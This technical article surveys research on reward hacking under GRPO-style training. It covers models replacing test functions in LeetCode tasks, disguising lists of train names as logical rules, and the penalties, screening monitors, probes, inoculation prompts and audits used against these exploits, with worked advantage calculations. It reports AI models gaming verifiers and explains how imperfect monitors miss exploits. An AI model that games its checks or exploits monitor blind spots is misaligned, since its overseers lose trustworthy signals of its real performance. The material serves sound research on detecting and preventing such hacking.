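Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proved that GRPO favors correct reasoning even though it rewards only the final answer. Let correct reasoning lead to an accepted answer with probability $\alpha$, and incorrect reasoning with probability $\beta_w$. If a fraction $p_c$ of rollouts reason correctly, then in large groups the average advantages are

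$$\text{correct: }\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta_w)}{\sigma},\qquad \text{incorrect: }-\frac{p_c(\alpha-\beta_w)}{\sigma}$$

Correct reasoning gets a positive average advantage whenever $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta_w$, so there is good reason to expect outcome rewards to work on ordinary mathematics, where sound reasoning usually gives the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. The researchers also compared a trained 32-billion-parameter model to its base model, counting a success only when a judge model approved the reasoning. The trained model did better at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

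The theorem assumes that correct reasoning passes more often than incorrect reasoning. A reliable exploit can break this assumption, because a replacement test function may pass more often than an honest attempt. A rare exploit can also benefit while the assumption holds, because the theorem averages over all incorrect reasoning. Suppose 20 percent of rollouts reason correctly and pass 90 percent of the time, 0.1 percent are exploits that always pass, and the rest pass 5 percent of the time. The average advantage is then about 1.64 for correct reasoning and −0.41 for incorrect reasoning, including the exploits, as the theorem predicts. But each exploit gets an advantage of about 1.88, so training reinforces it even though the assumption holds on average.

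### A list in place of a rule

Anyone who knows the task can easily recognize tampering with tests. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies an exploit that is harder to classify. Each task describes a set of trains and their cars, and labels each train as eastbound or westbound. The model must find a short logical rule that explains the labels. If all the eastbound trains have a red car and none of the westbound trains do, a valid answer is that a train is eastbound if it has a red car.

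```prolog
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).

eastbound(train0).
```

The second answer names the eastbound train or trains. The verifier checks only whether an answer labels the listed trains correctly, so both answers pass. Some models disguised their list of names as a rule. GPT-5, for example, wrote conditions that named individual cars one after another instead of a property the trains shared.

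The reversed labeling isn't absurd here. If the task had been to record which trains go east, the list would be the right answer and a general rule would be an odd one. The response and its reward would be the same under either task, and only the instruction to find a rule makes the list an exploit.

To catch such answers, the researchers renamed the trains and cars and ran the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of old names fails. On 1,000 tasks each, GPT-5 produced 4 answers that passed the original check and failed the renamed one, and GPT-5 nano produced 368. For GPT-5 mini, the number rose from 0 at low reasoning effort to 32 at medium effort and more than 80 at high effort. More than 90 percent of these answers came from the harder half of the tasks.

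Helff and colleagues attribute the behavior to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, since none of the models they classed as trained without it used the exploit. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two OLMo 3 models trained with verifiable rewards also gave no answers that used the exploit. OLMo 3.1, which had a longer run of the same kind of training, gave 13.

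Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with the original verifier and one with the renamed check, and scored both runs with both. In the run trained with the original verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the training reward kept rising while the score on renamed tasks leveled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. In the run trained with the renamed check, the gap stayed near zero. Both runs used the default OLMo 3 recipe, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the gap appeared without that extra amplification.

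The first run would have looked like steady progress from the training reward alone. The renamed check exposed the problem because the researchers knew that a train's name has nothing to do with its direction. But it catches only answers that depend on names, so a rule based on a coincidence, such as every eastbound train happening to have three cars, would pass both checks.

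## Correcting the advantage with information from outside the verifier

Moya and colleagues proved that no method based on the verifier's rewards alone can reliably reduce only exploits. A correction therefore needs another source of information, such as hidden tests, a classifier, a second language model or a human reviewer. When that source flags a rollout as an exploit, the developer can drop it, lower its reward before the algorithm computes advantages, or change its advantage afterward.

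### One group under each correction

Suppose a LeetCode group of 16 contains one exploit, three genuine solutions and twelve programs that compile but fail. The four accepted programs score 3.5 and the failures score 0.5. The table shows illustrative calculations of the advantages under GRPO if a monitor (anything that flags suspected exploits) correctly flags the exploit.

| Correction | Exploit | Each genuine solution | Each failure |
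|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| Drop the exploit | none | 2.00 | −0.50 |
| Subtract 3 points before normalization | −0.48 | 2.08 | −0.48 |
| Subtract 6 points before normalization | −2.32 | 1.81 | −0.26 |
| Subtract 100 points before normalization | −3.87 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Set the advantage to zero afterward | 0 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| Reverse the advantage afterward | −1.73 | 1.73 | −0.58 |

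A penalty applied before normalization changes every advantage in the group by changing the mean and the standard deviation. Subtracting 3 points lowers the mean from 1.25 to 1.06, so the genuine solutions stand out more. But a much larger penalty increases the standard deviation so much that a genuine solution and a failure get almost the same advantage. Once the penalty exceeds 12 points, even the failures get positive advantages.

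The size of the penalty matters most when the exploit is the only accepted program and the other fifteen all score 0.5. A penalty of 2.9 points leaves the exploit 0.1 points above the failures, and dividing by the standard deviation scales that gap back up to an advantage of 3.87. A penalty of 3.1 points gives an advantage of −3.87. At exactly 3 points, all the rewards are equal and the group produces no reward gradient, just as if the developer had dropped the exploit.

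Scaling the advantage afterward avoids this jump. Multiplying the exploit's advantage by 0.1 reduces it from 3.87 to 0.39 and leaves the other advantages unchanged. But the advantages no longer sum to zero, and a positive multiplier can only slow the exploit's growth.

### Penalties and screening in the LeetCode runs

*Steering RL Training* compares two of these corrections in the environment where unmonitored models ended up cheating in 79 percent of test responses. One is a 3-point penalty, equal to the reward for passing. The other, screening, drops flagged rollouts from the update. Each combination of correction and monitor ran for 200 steps with each of three random seeds.

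The most accurate monitor used the real tests, so it made no errors. Two noisier versions of it had 10 or 30 percent of their labels flipped at random. Two other monitors were more realistic and had no access to the real tests during training. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and the other was the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a judge.

| Monitor | With the penalty | With screening |
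|---|---|---|
| Real tests | About 0% exploits | 0.9% exploits |
| Real tests, 10% of labels flipped | 15% exploits on average; 1 of 3 runs broke out | Less effective than the penalty |
| Probe, about 80% accurate in the penalty runs | 0% exploits; no run broke out | 1 of 3 runs broke out |
| Judge, about 50% accurate during training | No run above 20% | 2 of 3 runs broke out |

A run counted as a breakout if exploits outnumbered correct responses at any step. Across all the monitors, exploits rose above 20 percent in four screening runs and one penalty run. Most runs ended with either the exploit suppressed or a hack rate of 40 to 60 percent, so three seeds give only a rough idea of how often each method fails.

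At the same monitor accuracy, screening left models with coding accuracy 2.3 percentage points higher than the penalty did (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). That is a noticeable difference when the untrained model solves only about 12 percent of the test problems. With the real tests as the monitor, both corrections beat ordinary training in an environment without the loophole. This surprised the researchers, who have no firm explanation for it.

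Screening removed every exploit from the update, but exploits still rose slowly to 0.9 percent because screening kept failed attempts to cheat, as well as correct programs that also replaced the test function. The correct programs continued to reinforce tampering, as they do in unmonitored training.

Suppose that one of the three genuine solutions in the example group also tampers. With screening, that solution gets an advantage of 2.00, and nothing pushes against its tampering. With a penalty of 3 points, it gets 2.08, but the exploit, which contains similar lines, gets −0.48. With a penalty of 6 points, the exploit's −2.32 outweighs the solution's 1.81, so by a rough estimate the combined push on those lines is negative.

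The problem worsened in longer runs. Wong and colleagues later trained for 400 steps with ten seeds, and four runs broke out even though screening removed every exploit. In one of them, failed attempts and correct programs that tampered eventually made up most of the remaining rollouts. A broader monitor that flags all tampering would address this but also discard some correct solutions.

### How accurate a monitor has to be

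Random errors make it possible to calculate how large a penalty has to be. Let $c$ be the share of exploits that the monitor flags, $f$ the share of honest attempts that it flags by mistake, and $L$ the penalty. On average, an exploit scores $3.5-cL$ and an honest failure scores $0.5-fL$. The exploit scores lower only if

$$L>\frac{3}{c-f}$$

The penalty must exceed 3.75 points if 10 percent of labels are flipped, and 7.5 points if 30 percent are. If half are flipped, no penalty is large enough. These thresholds are based on average rewards before normalization, so they indicate the direction of the pressure but not its exact size.

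In the *Steering RL Training* run where reward hacking became common despite a penalty, exploits made up around 20 percent of rollouts about 100 steps into training. The monitor still caught 90 percent of them, but the remaining 10 percent earned 3.5 points each, which raised the average for exploits to 0.8, compared with 0.5 for an unflagged failure. *Steering RL Training* calculates that a penalty of 4 points would have lowered the exploits' average to −0.1, but it would also have penalized honest programs more harshly when the monitor flagged them by mistake.

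Whether an exploit scores higher on average than an honest attempt also depends on how often honest attempts succeed. Wong and colleagues calculate that, with the same monitor and a 3-point penalty, an honest attempt averages 1.25 points if it succeeds 35 percent of the time. At a success rate of 20 percent, the average falls to 0.8, the same as for an exploit. On problems where honest attempts succeed less often than that, exploits average more points even though the monitor catches nine in ten of them.

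Khalifa and colleagues tested penalties smaller than the reward for passing. In their task, Countdown-Code, passing earns 1 point, and they subtracted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 for exploits. With these penalties, a single exploit in a group of eight gets a negative advantage only if at least six, four or two of the other rollouts, respectively, are genuine solutions. If all the others fail, the exploit gets the same positive advantage as it would without a penalty.

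All three penalties brought the hack rate below 20 percent while honest accuracy continued to improve, and larger penalties worked better. The penalties may have worked because the model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could solve many of the problems honestly. They also reduced cheating on other tasks. Among HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated fell from 38 percent without a penalty to 15 percent with the largest. The exploits were easy to detect here because comparing the files before and after showed whether the model had altered the problem or the test.

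### What mistaken flags cost

Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so penalizing a wrongly flagged program also discourages the lines that solve the problem. This probably explains why penalties reduced coding accuracy more than screening did.

Screening wastes the flagged rollout, because the algorithm computes the group's mean and standard deviation without it and its tokens contribute only to the KL penalty. When screening removes many rollouts, some groups have too few left to compare, and the effective batch shrinks. In one run with the probe, screening removed more than half of the rollouts. The exploits it missed then made up a large share of each update, and hacking spread quickly.

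Strong penalties can also make training collapse. Wong and colleagues tried penalties of up to 6 points, scaled to the monitor's score so that nearly every response lost some reward. The average penalty early in training was close to the reward for a correct answer, and 40 percent of the runs ended up producing almost no correct programs. Small penalties did not stop the exploit, and neither did monitors that rarely flagged anything.

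A monitor's accuracy before training does not reliably predict how useful it will be during training. Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 each classified about 85 percent of programs correctly before training, but models trained with Qwen3 235B as the judge solved 12.7 percent of the problems, while those trained with GLM 5.1 solved 19.4 percent. Monitors with random errors also did at least as well as realistic monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Training against a monitor favors the exploits it misses, because those earn full reward.

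The probe succeeded in the earlier study, but most runs with the later study's standard probe still ended in hacking. The earlier probe was trained on examples of the exploit itself, while the later one was trained on unrelated examples of deception and caught only 51 percent of exploits in a test before the training runs. When Wong and colleagues trained a new probe on cheating responses from three unmonitored runs and then repeated those runs with it, none ended in hacking. A monitor trained on the specific exploit works better, but the developer has to find the exploit first.

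The researchers had more success in a medical-advice task, where the model earned partial credit for agreeing with a patient's incorrect diagnosis. They made the monitor flag more responses, replaced hard questions with easier ones and used a more capable judge. The hack rate fell by 23.2 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, matching the rate in training without the loophole, without reducing accuracy. Unlike tampering in the LeetCode environment, agreeing with the patient was already fairly common before training, so this result is weaker evidence about rare exploits.

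### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction during training that permits or requests the exploit, then removes the instruction before deployment. Rewards and advantages are unchanged, so a rare exploit still gets a large advantage, but the update reinforces it in the presence of the instruction. The developer hopes the model will associate cheating with the instruction and behave normally without it.

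*Steering RL Training* compared models trained with different prompts. The researchers told some models that their sole objective was to pass the tests, asked others to look for loopholes so that researchers could find flaws in the environment, and explained the loophole directly to a third group. After the prompts were removed, some models rarely cheated, while others cheated almost all the time. Combining the first prompt with the explanation of the loophole prevented cheating most effectively, but it also reduced coding accuracy the most.

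Inoculation prompting worked better in Countdown-Code, where it nearly eliminated cheating at test time. Honest accuracy dropped early in training and only partly recovered, so Khalifa and colleagues found penalties preferable. They also tried the opposite prompt, which forbade the model to alter the tests. The stricter version of that prompt suppressed cheating, but honest accuracy fell to zero.

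Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already seen examples of the exploit during fine-tuning, whereas the model in the LeetCode experiment had to discover it. An instruction that describes a rare exploit also makes the model sample it more often, which speeds up the growth that the method is meant to confine to the prompt.

### A penalty based on the model's activations

Wu and Tang looked for a sign of cheating inside the model. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about everyday situations, none involving code. In one pair, the first sentence describes closing support tickets without fixing anything because the metric rewards closures, and the second describes fixing the underlying problem. They took the model's activations at the end of each sentence, subtracted the second sentence's activations from the first's in each pair, and averaged the differences over 60 pairs. They call the resulting direction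 in activation space the shortcut direction. It correctly separated all 20 remaining pairs.

Let $s_i$ be rollout $i$'s score along this direction and $z_i$ the number of standard deviations by which the score exceeds the group's average. Their method, advantage modification, lowers the reward of rollouts with above-average scores before GRPO normalizes the group. The better of their two versions multiplies the reward:

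$$r_i'=r_i\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{1+e^{-z_i}}\right)\quad\text{if } z_i>0$$

The other version subtracts $\alpha z_i$. Rollouts with below-average scores keep their original reward, so the model gains no reward by lowering its score further.

With $\alpha=2$, the multiplicative version lowers an exploit that scores two standard deviations above average from 3.5 points to −2.7, and a failed program with the same score from 0.5 to −0.4. It therefore takes much more from accepted rollouts than from failed ones, while the subtractive version takes 4 points from both.

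| Model and training | Hack rate | LeetCode accuracy | HumanEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, no correction | 99.9% | 1.2% | 57.3% |
| Phi-4-mini, subtractive | 64.8% | 4.2% | 58.9% |
| Phi-4-mini, multiplicative | 24.9% | 12.0% | 65.2% |
| Phi-4-mini, trained without the loophole | 2.5% | 15.2% | 68.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, no correction | 78.9% | 1.9% | 43.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, subtractive | 47.8% | 3.0% | 43.2% |
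| Llama-3.2-3B, multiplicative | 15.1% | 5.1% | 47.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, trained without the loophole | 1.9% | 6.8% | 48.7% |

The multiplicative version recovered most of the lost coding accuracy, but the remaining hack rates were far above those of models trained without the loophole. Removing the shortcut direction from the activations while the model wrote its responses was less effective and left hack rates of 72.3 and 53.4 percent.

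Normalization can undo a correction applied before it when a group contains only one exploit, although Wu and Tang argue for this order to prevent that. With $\alpha=1$, an exploit whose score is one standard deviation above average keeps 0.94 points, more than the 0.5 of an unpenalized failure. If all the failures keep their 0.5 points, normalization restores the exploit's advantage to 3.87. This may explain why the method had little effect on Phi-4-mini at $\alpha=1$, where the hack rate was 84.0 percent. At $\alpha=2$, the formula removes at least the whole reward from any rollout with an above-average score, so an accepted exploit with such a score ranks below an unpenalized failure.

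The same formula can also penalize correct programs that don't exploit the loophole. Because scores are relative to the group, some rollouts score above average even when none of them cheat, and any correct program that does so loses all its reward. In the environment without the loophole, however, the multiplicative version barely changed LeetCode accuracy (15.0 instead of 15.2 percent for Phi-4-mini, and 6.8 percent either way for Llama).

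### Auditing accepted rollouts

Moya and colleagues correct the gradient directly instead of changing rewards. They use audits to determine whether an accepted rollout is a genuine solution or an exploit. The simplest correction, pushing the model away from the exploits that audits find, can also make genuine solutions less likely because the two share parameters.

To prevent this, the researchers remove the part of the push that would change the overall acceptance rate. Let $p_H$ be the probability of an exploit, $p_G$ the probability of a genuine solution, and $g$ the gradient of their sum, the acceptance rate. The projected audit correction adds $-\lambda v$ to the ordinary gradient, where

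$$v=\nabla p_H-\frac{g\cdot\nabla p_H}{\|g\|^2}\,g$$

and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Since $v$ is perpendicular to $g$, the correction doesn't affect how fast the acceptance rate rises at that moment. Any probability it takes from exploits therefore goes to genuine solutions. With exact gradients and audits that cover every exploit, exploits become less likely and genuine solutions more likely whenever

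$$\lambda\|v\|^2>g\cdot\nabla p_H$$

The right-hand side is the rate at which ordinary training would increase the exploit's probability. The correction has to outweigh it.

The researchers tested this on their digit-replacement task, where ordinary GRPO had left only 2.2 percent of test responses correct. With the correction, 97.2 percent were correct when audits covered every accepted response, and 95.2 percent when they covered a random quarter of them. A partial audit can work because random selection keeps the correction pointing in the right direction on average, if each audited exploit counts for more to make up for those the audit missed.

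This experiment was a favorable case for the correction, since exploits and genuine solutions each made up at least 30 percent of responses at the start. If the model produces no genuine solutions, the gradient of the exploit's probability equals the gradient of the acceptance rate, so $v$ is zero and the correction does nothing. In the three-outcome model, the condition requires a $\lambda$ of only about 0.8 for the experiment's starting mix, but about 155 if exploits start at 0.09 percent and genuine solutions at 0.009 percent. These illustrative calculations suggest that the method is weakest on problems where exploits are rare and genuine solutions are even rarer.

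Random audits also find few rare exploits. In the first 80 steps of the LeetCode runs, at the model's starting rates, the verifier would accept about 4,100 genuine solutions and at most 18 exploits. Auditing a quarter of these accepted solutions would take about 1,000 checks and find four or five exploits at most. Weighting each of those four times as heavily, to account for the unaudited exploits, would make the correction very noisy. If the developer has an automatic check that can easily audit every accepted solution, it would be simpler to use that check as the verifier.
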